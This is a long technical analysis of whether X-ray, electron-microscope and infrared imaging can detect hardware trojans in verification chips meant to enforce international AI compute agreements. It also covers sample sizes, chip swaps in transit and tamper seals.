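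Noise sets a lower limit on the error rate. Let the contrast-to-noise ratio be the difference in density between metal and insulator, divided by the random variation in the measured density of one via. If the variation follows a bell curve and the threshold lies halfway between the two materials, the error rate falls very steeply as this ratio rises:

| Contrast-to-noise ratio | Errors in a billion vias | Checking time at one minute each | Relative number of photons |
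|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.2 million | 50 working years | 1 |
| 8 | 32,000 | 3 working months | 2.6 |
| 10 | 290 | 5 hours | 4 |
| 12 | 1 | 1 minute | 5.8 |

The minimum X-ray dose of 1.1 MGy calculated earlier for a 19 nm scan assumed a ratio of 5 for a copper cube of that size. That ratio gives an error rate of 0.62%, which matches SAMSEM's by coincidence. If a via were no larger than the cube, raising the ratio to 12 would increase the minimum dose to about 6.3 MGy. A larger via needs a lower dose because the program can average over it. A via 32 nm wide and 60 nm tall has the volume of about nine cubes, so averaging triples the ratio to 15, and noise should hardly matter on a 16 nm chip.

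A second scan also removes random errors. At a ratio of 8, rescanning the 32,000 flagged places would leave about one false alarm. But it would not correct errors that recur in every scan, such as those caused by the missing cone or by a prior assumption like the one that made the NIST program merge neighbouring vias.

One wrong via can change what a chip does. *Reverse Engineering x86 Processor Microcode* (2019) describes a processor with a read-only memory that stores bits in the positions of its vias. Its three blocks of 30 kB hold about 720,000 bits of microcode, the low-level instructions that control how the processor carries out its commands. At an error rate of 0.62%, about 4,500 of those bits would be wrong. The design allows a partial check, because two vias in the same bit position would cause a short circuit. If the program finds both, it has made a mistake.

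### What X-ray volumes still lack

X-ray images avoid the torn vias and missing wires that delayering caused in SAMSEM's test images. But there is no comparable measurement of how often software misreads an X-ray volume. The papers usually report resolution, and some report a bit error rate, the share of voxels that the program assigns to the wrong material. *Advantage of Machine Learning over Maximum Likelihood in Limited-Angle Low-Photon X-Ray Tomography* (2021) defines the average rate for a circuit of copper and silicon as

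average error rate = η₀ × p₀ + η₁ × p₁

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of silicon and copper, and η₀ and η₁ are the error rates for each.

The average error rate can be low even when the circuit is wrong. If vias fill 2% of a layer and the program misses all of them, η₁ is 1 and η₀ is 0, but the average error rate is only 2%. A break in a wire can affect the average even less, because it may involve only two or three voxels. The electron-microscope results show the same problem. U-Net, an older network, classified 96.6% of pixels correctly, compared with 97.2% for SAMSEM, but U-Net made six times as many connection errors.

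The choice of reference can also hide errors. Like the test of the trained network described earlier, *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* scores its result against the full X-ray reconstruction and leaves out the layers that were ambiguous there. An inspector can't leave out those layers, because a trojan might be hidden in one of them.

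Tracing is particularly difficult in depth because vertical blurring in an X-ray volume of a flat chip can make two wires that cross in neighbouring layers appear to touch. A program may then mistakenly record a via between them. Electron microscopy largely avoids this problem because it images the surface after each delayering step, so wires and vias from different depths mostly appear in separate pictures. Transistors are even harder to trace than wires because their silicon hardly stands out from the oxide. The program would have to identify cells mainly from their gates, contacts and lowest wires.

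SAMSEM probably can't be applied to X-ray volumes without retraining either, because it learned from electron-microscope images. It would need X-ray scans with the correct wires marked. Gehrmann and colleagues found that the model performed better on unfamiliar chips when it had trained on more chips, and the improvement had not levelled off at seven. X-ray researchers have scanned only a handful. They could simulate more training images from layout files, as some electron-microscope teams do, but the simulation would have to include the blur, noise and missing directions of a real scan.

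Karadağ and colleagues propose using electron microscopes to image chips whose designs and manufacturing rules are both open, so that researchers can legally publish the images alongside the designs. An X-ray scan of such a chip would let researchers count the missed and falsely detected vias, giving them the error rate for the billion-via calculation.

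## Which alterations would show up, and which would not?

A sufficiently sharp scan of the right area should reveal almost any alteration that adds, removes or moves metal. It would probably miss a change in the silicon's doping or in the charge stored in a memory cell, and it can't reveal a flaw that was already in the approved design. The claim in the subtitle of Levi and Aeppli's article, that no hardware trojan can hide from ptychographic laminography, is therefore too strong.

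This table ranks the alterations roughly from the easiest to see to the hardest:

| Alteration | Physical trace | What would reveal it | Shown with X-rays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added block of several hundred cells | New cells and wires in an empty area | Tens of nanometres, perhaps less | No |
| Rerouted wire | Metal in a different place | About half the pitch of the wires | Partly, with a false pattern in the layout file |
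| One added gate or capacitor | A few contacts and short wires | Tens of nanometres | No |
| Cell swapped for a look-alike | Different connections inside the cell | Half the pitch of the finest wires, or better | No |
| Thinned wire | Less metal | A fraction of the wire's width | Only natural flaws |
| Changed doping | About one atom in a few hundred | Chemical or electrical contrast | Only gallium in plain silicon |
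| Changed data in flash memory | Trapped charge | An electrical measurement | No |
| Flaw in the approved design | None | Design review | Impossible |

Nobody appears to have scanned a chip containing a real trojan. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues noted in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that every trojan known at the time came from academia. The ranking therefore relies on the physics of the scan and on tests with electron microscopes.

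### Added blocks and rerouted wires

A trojan that waits for a rare trigger needs circuitry to detect it. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) reports that conventional triggers that count events take hundreds of gates. A simple standard cell at the 16 nm node covers roughly 0.2 µm², so 300 of them cover about 60 µm², or about 240 resolution elements in an overview scan with a resolution of 500 nm. The scan couldn't separate the cells, but it might show more metal than the layout calls for, although the foundry's filler squares would weaken this clue. The block would be obvious in a scan with a resolution of 18.9 nm.

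A rerouted wire leaves metal where the layout has insulator, and insulator where the layout has metal. An X-ray volume contains every metal layer, unlike the backside images that Puschner and colleagues used, and the wires in the upper layers are wide enough to show up in a fairly coarse scan. The only evidence so far is the false pattern that Holler and colleagues planted in a layout file.

A cut can be much harder to see than a new wire. Some designers protect their circuits from copying with dummy contacts, which look normal from above but don't conduct. If the break in a contact is a flat gap a few nanometres thick, the structure changes mainly in the vertical direction, so most of the gap's signal lies in the missing cone of a laminography scan. A whole-chip scan at 18.9 nm resolution would probably show the contact as unbroken.

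### One added gate

Yang and colleagues set out to make a trojan with a rare trigger as small as possible, and replaced the hundreds of gates with a capacitor and a few transistors. The circuit taps a wire that seldom switches in normal use. Each time the wire switches, a small capacitor C₁ charges to the supply voltage V and then shares its charge with a larger one, C₂. If C₂ was at voltage V₀ before, it rises by

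ΔV = C₁ × (V − V₀) / (C₁ + C₂)

A program that makes the wire switch rapidly can charge C₂ past a threshold, and the circuit then changes the bit that decides whether a program has full control of the processor. If C₂ is nine times as large as C₁, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap between C₂'s voltage and the supply voltage, so without leakage C₂ passes half the supply voltage after seven switches. When the wire stops switching, the charge leaks away and the trojan resets. The team built the trojan into an open-source processor, the OR1200, and had the chip manufactured. A varied set of ordinary test programs didn't trigger it.

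The trojan is tiny, but it is large relative to the resolution of a fine X-ray scan. The team limited the capacitor to tens of femtofarads at most. With an oxide 2 nm thick, a 10-femtofarad capacitor takes up about 0.6 µm². That area covers only two or three resolution elements in a 500 nm scan, but around 1,600 at 18.9 nm. The gate also needs contacts and wires in a space that the layout shows as empty.

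The best evidence that imaging can find such an addition comes from Puschner and colleagues, whose blue team found all 16 added cells with an electron microscope. An X-ray scan of the same area at a similar resolution should do as well, as long as the software doesn't misclassify the new metal as the foundry's filler.

### Cells that look alike

A replaced cell is harder to detect than an added one because the cell's outline stays the same. The three trojans that Puschner's blue team missed were all replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same images to find out whether the team missed them because of poor image quality or because of the cells themselves.

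They reduced each type of cell to the positions of its vias, combining up to 50 examples so that noise and dust mostly cancelled out. They then laid pairs of cells with the same width and different functions over each other:

score = 1 − (matched vias / all vias in both cells)

If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.25, and if the via patterns are identical, it is 0. The average score was between 0.63 and 0.65 for the three older nodes and 0.5 for the 28 nm node, so the cells on the newest chip look more alike. Five pairs at 28 nm scored 0, as did one at 90 nm and one at 40 nm. The 65 nm library had none, though its closest pair scored 0.03.

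Most of these pairs are opposites, such as an inverter and a buffer, which passes its input on unchanged. By the team's counts, the 28 nm chip contains about 9,600 cells of the nine types in its five identical pairs. An attacker could have swapped any of these cells for one with the same via pattern.

The new method did better than the original one on the 24 replacements that the red team had made, six on each chip:

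| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by Puschner and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Their false alarms | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| Found by Dorschel and colleagues | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Their false alarms | 30 | More than 5,000 | 16 | 91 |

Bright specks in the 65 nm images, which the program mistook for vias, caused the many false alarms there. The perfect score also depends on the red team having picked cells at random rather than choosing look-alikes. When Dorschel and colleagues tested the five identical pairs at 28 nm, their method missed a very large share of the swaps.

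A few such swaps can do serious damage. The team laid out a small open-source processor, the Ibex, in 65 nm and 28 nm versions. Swapping three cells in the first and two in the second, without moving any wires, made the processor treat every program as if it had full privileges. The team tested these designs only in simulation. A simple functional test would expose this trojan, because any program that attempts a forbidden operation succeeds. A version with a hidden trigger would need many more swaps.

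Dorschel and colleagues doubt that better imaging can solve the problem. They expect the lowest metal layer of an XOR cell and its opposite, an XNOR, to look nearly or exactly the same. But the two cells behave differently, so unless they differ in doping, some wire or gate line inside them has to differ. The backside images show vias and the insulating trenches between transistors, while an X-ray volume also contains the wires and, on chips with metal gates, the gate lines. X-rays might therefore distinguish some pairs that the electron microscope could not, if they can resolve the chip's finest features. Nobody seems to have tested this.

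A cheaper solution for a new verification chip is to design it without the nine cell types. When Dorschel and colleagues told the design software not to use them at 28 nm, the circuit grew by 0.013% and used 0.022% more power. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced.

### Thinned wires

*DELTA*, a paper on trojans with analog triggers, lists changed dimensions among the alterations a factory can make. A thinner wire works at first but may fail early, because the current gradually pushes copper atoms out of place until a gap opens.

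As a rough rule, a wire's lifetime falls with the square of the current density. To cut the lifetime to a tenth, an attacker would have to narrow a 32 nm wire to about 10 nm. An 18.9 nm scan would show the narrowed wire as a line with about a third of the usual brightness. Removing a quarter of the width, or 8 nm, would nearly halve the lifetime. A 4 nm scan of a small piece could measure that change directly, but a coarser scan could detect it only by averaging along the wire.

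X-ray images of the Intel processor have already shown natural flaws of this general kind. Levi and Aeppli saw imperfections in the connections between layers, and roughness where the copper met the surrounding glass. Every chip has some flaws and the layout file doesn't list them, so a slightly thin wire could be either sabotage or an ordinary defect. Comparing many chips would help, because a wire that is thin in the same place on all of them is more suspicious. Attackers could also weaken the barrier that holds the copper in place, but it is only a few nanometres thick, so a whole-chip scan would not resolve it.

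### Changed doping

Manufacturers dope silicon with small amounts of boron, phosphorus or arsenic to make it p-type or n-type. Becker and colleagues showed how an attacker could build a trojan by changing only this doping. In their example, the attacker makes an inverter always output 1. Replacing the p-type doping in one transistor with n-type permanently connects the output to the power supply, and a similar change in the other transistor disconnects the output from ground. The metal layers, gates and transistor outlines stay the same.

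The team applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts one 128-bit random number with another to produce its output. The trojan fixes one of the two numbers completely and all but 32 bits of the other. That leaves about four billion possibilities, few enough for an attacker who knows the fixed bits to try them all. The output still passes a standard set of NIST randomness tests. The chip's self-test compares a checksum with a stored value, so the attacker picks fixed bits that give the right checksum. A verification chip with such a generator might create secret keys that a rival could guess and use to forge the chip's reports.

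Their other example left the logic unchanged, so no test of the chip's outputs can find this kind of trojan. The trojan altered the power consumption of two gates in an encryption circuit, so that someone who measured the chip's power use could work out the key.

Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that these changes are visible under an electron microscope, though Becker and colleagues had believed they would be very hard to see with microscopes. They polished a 180 nm test chip down to its contacts and scanned it with electrons. The beam charges the surface, and how quickly the charge is replaced depends on the doping beneath each contact. A contact connected to a large conducting region stays at a low voltage and looks bright, while an isolated one looks dark.

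This let Sugawara and colleagues distinguish all four combinations of doping and surrounding silicon, while an ordinary light microscope showed hardly any difference. They needed four times the usual magnification in each direction, and therefore up to 16 times as many images. The cost estimate quoted earlier for the contact layer is based on this increase.

The test chip was old and the team knew what to look for, so the result doesn't give an error rate for a modern processor. *Plasma FIB Deprocessing of Integrated Circuits from the Backside* reports visible doping contrast over a larger area, about 800 by 800 µm, on the back of an Opteron processor. However, Dorschel and colleagues expect imaging an entire die this way to be extremely costly.

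X-ray ptychography can't use the same trick, because it measures electron density and not surface voltage. Suppose that one atom in 500 is a dopant, and that an attacker replaces boron, which has 5 electrons, with arsenic, which has 33. A silicon atom has 14, so the density changes by

(33 − 5) / (14 × 500) = 0.4%

The difference between copper and glass is about 640 times as large as the difference made by a dopant swap. The number of photons needed rises with the square of that ratio, so detecting the swap in a region 19 nm across would take about 400,000 times as many photons as detecting copper. This makes the approach impractical on current chips. On a very old chip, where the doped regions are ten times larger in every direction, the requirement would fall by a factor of 10,000.

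### Could X-ray fluorescence map the dopants?

Holler and colleagues suggest detecting dopants by X-ray fluorescence, which would need only an extra detector beside the sample, but they give no data.

The most relevant measurement is by Masteghin, Gervais and colleagues (2023), in *Detection Sensitivity Limit of Hundreds of Atoms with X-Ray Fluorescence Microscopy*. They implanted gallium in silicon and scanned it with a spot about 15 nm wide at a US synchrotron. They could detect as few as about 3,000 gallium atoms with one second per point, and 650 by summing 16 points along a line. Earlier experiments of this kind needed at least 100,000 atoms and had a resolution of only about a micrometre.

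These numbers allow a rough estimate for a chip. If one atom in 500 is a dopant and the doped region is 50 nm deep, the beam passes through about 5 dopant atoms per square nanometre. Gallium atoms at that density would add 2.8 counts per second to a background of 7.4. Distinguishing this signal from the background with an error rate of 2.3% would take about nine seconds per region. Scanning one region in each transistor would take 28 years for a square millimetre containing 100 million transistors, and the error rate would produce more than two million false alarms. A brighter beam would help a great deal, and Masteghin and colleagues think planned upgrades might even make single atoms detectable.

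Gallium is also easier to detect by fluorescence than the common dopants. Boron's X-rays are too low in energy to escape through the wiring, and most of phosphorus's are absorbed within about 2 µm of silicon. Arsenic's can get out, but exciting them takes a beam of at least 11.9 keV, nearly twice the energy used in the Swiss scans. On a finished chip, the tungsten in the contacts would also add a strong background at nearby energies. Fluorescence might therefore find arsenic where it doesn't belong, but it can't confirm that a transistor has the right boron doping. Many modern p-type transistors also contain germanium, which is easier to detect, but an attacker could change only the dopant and leave the germanium in place.

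### Memory contents and firmware

Whether a scan would reveal an altered program depends on how the chip stores the program. If the chip encodes the bits in the positions of vias, as in the microcode memory described earlier, a scan that can trace vias can also reveal the data.

Changes to antifuse memory are harder to detect. To write a bit, the chip applies a high voltage that punches a hole through an insulating layer. IOActive (2025), a security company, found that all the bits look the same in an ordinary electron microscope image, so it used voltage contrast to read them. An X-ray scan would have to resolve the hole, in an oxide often only a few nanometres thick.

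Changes to data stored in flash memory are harder still to detect. A storage gate 50 nm on a side contains nearly 90 million electrons, and a stored bit might add a thousand, which changes the electron density by only about one part in 90,000. The X-rays might also disturb the charge. Ordinary working memory holds no data once the power is off.

Firmware that the chip loads after inspection would not show up either. Inspectors have to read it out electrically and compare it with an approved copy. They can use imaging to check the readout circuit, because an altered circuit could report the approved firmware while the chip runs something else.

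### A flaw in the approved design

Comparing a scan with the layout file reveals only differences between the two. If the file already contains a trojan, a factory that follows the file will build it, the scan will match, and the chip will pass, even if the scan's resolution is improved. Yang et al. and Dorschel et al. both assume that the approved design is sound.

A dishonest employee, a hacker or an outside supplier of circuit blocks could plant something at this stage. *Two Countermeasures* points out that modified design software could too. The flaw may not look like an addition. If a designer picks a weak constant for an encryption scheme, for example, every gate and wire is still where it should be.

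Reviewers therefore have to examine the design before manufacture. *Design for Assurance* (2023) describes several methods for checking circuit blocks from outside suppliers. Reviewers can search for inputs that are likely to activate a trojan, or look for parts of the circuit that almost never switch. Machine learning can detect trojans similar to known ones, but its accuracy depends on the examples in its training data. None of these methods proves that a large design is free of trojans, which is a strong reason to keep a verification chip small and let all parties read its design.

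The parties would still need this review even if they recovered the netlist from the images. They would have to decide whether the circuit is malicious, with fewer clues than the original design files provide.

### Choosing an alteration to suit the scan

An adversary who knows the scan's resolution and coverage would avoid the alterations at the top of the table and could instead make a change that is too small to resolve, lies outside the scanned region, or barely shows up in X-rays. Planting the flaw in the design would remove the need to hide a change from the scan.

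However, Yang and colleagues describe a trade-off between hiding a trojan from inspection and hiding it from testing. A doping trojan adds no parts, so it can use only existing circuits, and it is hard to give it a sophisticated trigger. Without one, it is always active, and tests are more likely to find it. A trojan with a good trigger usually needs extra parts, which a scan can show. Combining imaging with electrical tests leaves an attacker far fewer options than either method alone, although the altered power consumption in Becker and colleagues' second example could escape both. Becker and colleagues also think that the attacker's hardest task is probably to understand the design and the test procedure well enough to find a suitable place for the trojan.

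Inspectors can make that task harder by choosing where to do fine scans only after the chips have been made. They can also ask for a design without look-alike cells or camouflage, since ease of inspection matters more for a verification chip than protection from copying. Sugawara and colleagues note that the techniques companies use to protect their circuits from copying also help to hide trojans.

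Changed doping remains the largest gap in what X-ray imaging can detect, and the best-tested way to find it is to delayer some chips and examine them with an electron microscope. But *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that an attacker may alter only part of a batch. Inspectors may then destroy only unaltered chips.

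## Could every verification chip be checked, or only a sample?

X-ray imaging at a resolution fine enough for modern wires could check only a sample of the verification chips that a large agreement would need. Checking every chip is conceivable if there are thousands instead of millions, the dies measure only a few square millimetres, and the designers choose an older process node. Infrared imaging could inspect every chip with cheap equipment, but in much less detail.

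### How many chips an agreement would need

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an analysis of ways to enforce AI agreements, starts from a compute threshold, the amount of computing power above which a violation becomes possible. Inspectors have to verify all computing power above this threshold. The analysis counts only AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run large AI models, and not consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors.

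In *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, Satariano, Mozur and colleagues use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate that data centres hold about 20 million AI chips in 2026. They expect about 200 million by the end of 2028, because the number doubles roughly every nine months. That forecast may be too high for estimating the number of verification chips. Each one has to be attached to a physical accelerator, so the number of accelerators matters more than their computing power. In Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the nine-month doubling refers to the computing power of newly sold chips, which grows faster than the number sold because newer chips are more powerful. In the third quarter of 2026, for example, shipments of Google's AI chips rose by about 65% to roughly 800,000, while their computing power doubled.

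The next question is where the verification chips would sit. Baker and colleagues describe network taps, devices that record the data passing between AI chips, and consider putting one on every accelerator or one on every server. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes servers with eight of Nvidia's older accelerators and racks with 72 of its newer ones. For 20 million accelerators, that gives:

| One verification chip for each | Chips needed |
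|---|---|
| Accelerator | 20 million |
| Server of 8 accelerators | 2.5 million |
| Rack of 72 accelerators | 280,000 |

Devices that monitor only the data entering and leaving a data centre, like the one Cankaya and colleagues proposed, would need the fewest verification chips. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. If each site needed 100 such devices, with one critical chip in each, they would need 8,600 chips in total. Ten thousand is therefore a reasonable low estimate for a worldwide agreement.

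If the accelerators did the verifying themselves, inspectors would have far more silicon to scan. Nvidia had shipped 3 million of its Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025, and each contains two large dies. Baker and colleagues suggest scanning only parts of a chip, such as its security module. But they warn that the module could be a decoy, so inspectors would have to trace its connections to the rest of the chip.

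### What one beamline could image

Suppose that the ten-thousandfold increase in coherent flux that Holler and colleagues hoped for arrives in full, and that a scan can use all of it. One square centimetre then takes about 20 days, or 480 hours, at a resolution of 19 nm. With 5,000 hours of beam a year, one beamline can image

5,000 / 480 ≈ 10 dies

of that size per year. Ten thousand dies would take about 960 beamline-years. The world has only a few dozen synchrotrons, and they have many other users.

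A smaller die changes the answer more than anything else the designers can control:

| Die and scan | Time per die | Dies per beamline per year | Beamline-years for 10,000 dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm² at 19 nm, full gain in flux | 20 days | 10 | 960 |
| 4 mm² at 19 nm, full gain | 19 hours | 260 | 38 |
| 4 mm² at 19 nm, 40-fold gain | 200 days | 1 | 9,600 |
| 4 mm² at 50 nm, Holler and colleagues' prediction | Up to 5 days | 42 | 240 |
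| 4 mm² at 50 nm, full gain and fourth-power law | 24 minutes | 13,000 | 0.8 |

The two estimates for 50 nm differ by a factor of about 300. The lower one assumes that photon supply is the only limit, which was far from true of the coarse scan in 2019. Mounting and aligning a die could also take longer than a 24-minute scan. A better source alone might bring the 40-fold gain, but at that level even small dies are impractical to scan at 19 nm.

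A circuit takes less time to scan if it is made on an older process node, because the wires are wider. If everything is twice as wide, the die has four times the area, but each square micrometre needs only a sixteenth of the photons, so the scan takes a quarter of the time. At the 40 nm node, the tightest wires have a pitch of roughly 120 nm, so a resolution of 50 nm is enough to separate them.

Not every verification chip can be this simple. Baker and colleagues estimate that a tap on a server's connections would receive around 100 gigabytes per second, and a tap on a single accelerator's connections several times that or more. A small chip at the 40 nm node could hold keys and sign reports, but it might be too slow to process that traffic. If a faster chip prepares the data for it, the inspectors have to check the faster chip too.

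### Every inspected chip has to survive

A state can deploy a chip after inspection only if the chip still works. At 50 nm resolution, the smallest possible dose is about nine times the dose that made a 22 nm transistor leak heavily. It falls below that level only at around 100 nm. Wider wires can be imaged at coarser resolution, so they make a full check faster and less likely to damage the chip.

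The scan must also not shorten the chip's life. A chip damaged by X-rays could pass its tests the next day but fail a year later in a rival's data centre, and the other parties would have to decide whether it wore out or the rival disabled it. With millions of chips, even a small rise in the failure rate would produce many such disputes.

Thinning and repackaging would also destroy some chips, so the parties would have to order spares. This work is best done before deployment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that adding a secure processor and a tamper-proof enclosure to existing chips or servers would take one to three years. It estimates two to five years for new accelerators with stronger security, including the time to replace most of the old ones. Inspectors could do part of their work in that period, but the preparation would have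 to start well before the agreement took effect.

### How large a sample has to be

If a fraction p of a large batch carries an alteration and the inspectors check n chips at random, the chance that they catch at least one altered chip is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip, a sample needs about 3/p chips, where p is the fraction of chips that are altered. If 1% are altered, that means 299 chips. The same number is enough for a batch of 100,000 or 20 million, because the sample is a small part of either. With dies of 4 mm² and the full gain in flux, one beamline could scan all 299 chips at 19 nm in about 14 months of its normal schedule.

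Sampling works much less well when the attacker alters only a few chips. In a batch of 10,000:

| Altered chips | Random chips to check for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 100 | About 290 |
| 10 | About 2,600 |
| 2 | About 7,800 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

If only one chip in a batch is altered, the chance of finding it equals the share of the batch that inspectors check, so sampling saves almost nothing.

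A detection chance below 95% may still deter a state that would face serious consequences if caught. If 1% of the chips are altered, checking 69 random chips gives an even chance of finding at least one. If inspectors repeat this for a new batch every quarter, a state that alters 1% of every batch has a 94% chance of being caught within a year.

The formula assumes that a scan always reveals an altered chip. If a scan succeeded only half the time and failures were independent, inspectors could compensate by doubling the sample. But the altered chips in a batch would probably all carry the same alteration. If that alteration is a change in doping, the X-ray scan will miss it in every chip, however large the sample.

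A sample of a few hundred chips out of a million is cheap enough to destroy, which is a reason to examine at least some of the sample with an electron microscope. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a paper on processors with protected areas for secret computation, notes that destructive checks need a "cut-and-choose" protocol, in which one party supplies more chips than the other needs. The other party picks some at random to take apart and, if those are clean, puts the rest into service.

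Delayering may also be faster. Puschner and colleagues' microscope needed roughly 25 hours per square millimetre for one layer. At that pace, 15 layers of a 4 mm² die would take about 1,500 hours, less than a third of the time for an X-ray scan at 19 nm with a 40-fold gain in flux. Buying more microscopes is also far easier than building another synchrotron. With X-rays, however, a second party can rescan a disputed chip.

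### When one altered chip is enough

Whether sampling is good enough depends on how many altered chips a cheater needs. Baker and colleagues are concerned with projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. If each accelerator has its own verification chip, a state that wants to hide a project on 10,000 accelerators needs about 10,000 altered chips. If the state has 2 million accelerators, that is 0.5% of its verification chips, and about 600 random checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip.

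The same project is easier to hide in a larger stock of chips, so equal sample sizes would not give both sides equal assurance. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the 20 million chips are distributed the same way, about 14 million are in the United States, and inspectors there would need around 4,300 random checks.

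One altered chip can be enough in some designs:

- **A single exit.** If one device records everything that leaves a data centre, altering that device can hide the results of a whole forbidden project.
- **A shared key.** If all the chips sign their reports with the same secret key, one chip that leaks the key lets someone forge reports from all of them.
- **A controlling chip.** Baker and colleagues describe an attack in which a malicious processor gives unrecorded instructions to AI chips that are themselves sound.
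- **Theft.** A chip that sees unencrypted data could leak a valuable AI model from the data centre where it sits. The state that owns the model would suffer even if every other chip were clean.

Designers can avoid some of these weaknesses. If every chip has its own key and the parties can revoke it, a leaked key affects only that chip's reports. For hardware that the inspecting side operates, Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on devices from different suppliers and comparing the results, which would expose a backdoor unless the suppliers had coordinated it. They also propose several independent forms of verification, including whistleblower programmes and staff interviews, so one compromised chip would not necessarily defeat the whole agreement. But if any part of the design depends on a single chip, the parties should check every chip used there.

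### Masks, wafers and random choice

The sampling formula holds only if every chip is equally likely to be chosen and the manufacturer can't predict the choice. The inspectors should therefore draw the sample after manufacture, and preferably after delivery. Otherwise a factory could send clean chips to the inspectors and altered ones to a particular customer. Who draws the sample depends on whom the parties trust.

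Some alterations are easy to catch because a change in a mask appears in every chip printed from it. If all the dies have the same pattern, inspecting one chip can reveal the change. But many small dies share a mask. A modern machine normally prints an area of at most 26 by 33 mm at once, which has room for about 200 dies of 4 mm², and an attacker could alter one of them and leave the others clean.

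If the factory alters only one of 200 die positions on a mask, 0.5% of all the chips carry the alteration, and random sampling needs about 600 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. If the inspectors can establish which position each die came from, they can check one from each position and need only 200 checks. This would also make detection certain, provided that the factory used only one set of masks and the scan can reveal the change.

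A dishonest factory might use a second mask to make altered chips on a few wafers. A standard 300 mm wafer holds about 17,000 dies of 4 mm², so an agreement that required one chip per rack would need 280,000 chips, or about 17 wafers. One altered wafer would be 6% of the supply, and about 50 random checks would probably expose it. With 20 million chips from about 1,200 wafers, catching one altered wafer would take about 3,500 checks.

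These calculations don't cover changes made after the wafer leaves the factory. An attacker could edit finished chips with an ion beam or swap dies at the packaging plant, and could do this to as few chips as they like.

### Keeping the inspected chip and the deployed chip the same

An honest inspection is worth little if someone can replace the chip on the way to the data centre. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (Huang, 2023) describes this as a gap between the time of check and the time of use. A chip sent to the Swiss Light Source and back passes through many hands, which creates the risk of what Huang calls an "evil courier" attack. Sampling has the same problem, because someone can replace a few chips after a batch passes inspection.

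One remedy is to fingerprint the chip electronically with a physical unclonable function (PUF), a circuit whose outputs depend on small random differences between the chip's transistors. The inspectors send the chip a series of numbers and record its outputs. They later send some of the same numbers to the chip in the data centre, and a replacement should give different outputs. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* cites several proposals that use a PUF or a random number generator to identify a chip and track it through the supply chain.

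The inspectors would have to record the answers after the X-ray scan, since radiation may change them. They should also record answers from the chips in the batch that they don't scan. Even then, a matching answer shows only that it came from the original chip. An attacker could leave that chip connected and pass the questions on to it while a second chip did the rest of the work. An attacker could also alter the original chip without disturbing the PUF.

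A physical seal protects against some of these attacks. Huang suggests covering an inspected chip with opaque epoxy and sprinkling glitter on top. The flakes settle in a random pattern, which inspectors can photograph and compare with a later photograph. To open the seal without being detected, someone would have to put every flake back in its place. For a verification chip, the seal should also cover the connections, so that nobody can insert another device between the chip and the machine it monitors.

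A seal guards only against later swaps, so if a chip was swapped before sealing, the parties have sealed the wrong one. They should therefore check the chip's fingerprint and apply the seal on the same occasion, with both sides watching.

### Looking through the silicon with infrared light

Huang's method avoids most of the transport problem by inspecting the chip where it will be used. Silicon blocks visible light but becomes transparent at wavelengths between 1,000 and 1,100 nm. Ordinary camera sensors can still detect some light in that range, though manufacturers add a filter to block it.

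Huang removed the filter from a camera and shone 1,070 nm infrared LEDs at the back of a chip on its circuit board. The light passed through the silicon and reflected off the lowest metal layers back to the camera. At 1,000 nm, a camera sensor is about a tenth as sensitive as it is at its best wavelength, and 0.3 mm of silicon lets through about a tenth of the light. The signal is therefore about 100 times weaker than in ordinary photography, but a bright lamp and an exposure of several seconds make up for this.

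The images show the main parts of a chip. In a touchscreen controller 3.9 mm wide, Huang could identify blocks of memory, data converters and a large area of standard cells. A closer view of a 55 nm chip showed some of the larger transistors near its edge. Huang expects the method to measure the size of a memory block to within a few rows or columns, even on much newer chips.

The wavelength of the light limits the resolution to about a micrometre. A standard cell at the 28 nm node is only about 0.8 µm tall, so the camera can't show which cell is which, let alone a moved wire. The method is faster and cheaper, though. A die 2 mm on a side fits into a single photograph. If each chip took one minute, one camera could photograph 280,000 chips in about 4,700 hours, and 38 cameras running continuously could photograph 20 million in a year. Each photon carries far too little energy to damage the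 insulators as X-rays do.

The back of the silicon has to be accessible. Many small chips and flip-chip packages already leave it exposed, but any heat sink or lid would have to come off. Wiring on the back would block the view, but a verification chip made at an older node wouldn't have any.

### Designing a chip so that a coarse look is enough

An attacker who knows about the infrared inspection would make a trojan too small to see. Huang's answer is to design the chip so that a small trojan can't work without being noticed. The chip tests itself by combining values from its normal operation into a checksum. A trojan that changes the chip's behaviour must then fake the right checksum, which requires storing its own copy of those values. Every stored bit adds a memory cell and a handful of gates to the trojan.

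Huang estimates that at the 28 nm node, a few bits would make the trojan cover several square micrometres, which should visibly change how the chip scatters infrared light. The designers may also have to measure how fast signals travel along many paths, to stop an attacker from spreading the extra gates thinly over the chip. Simpler protections would not work. For example, if a circuit runs properly only when it receives a secret key, anyone who knows the key can bypass this protection with a few gates.

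This idea is promising but has little evidence so far. Huang calls the estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and the paper shows images of ordinary chips but doesn't test the method on an altered one. The self-test might also miss a trojan that leaks information without changing any of the values the test checks. The infrared camera still wouldn't detect changes in doping, though Huang expects a hardened design to make such attacks more difficult.

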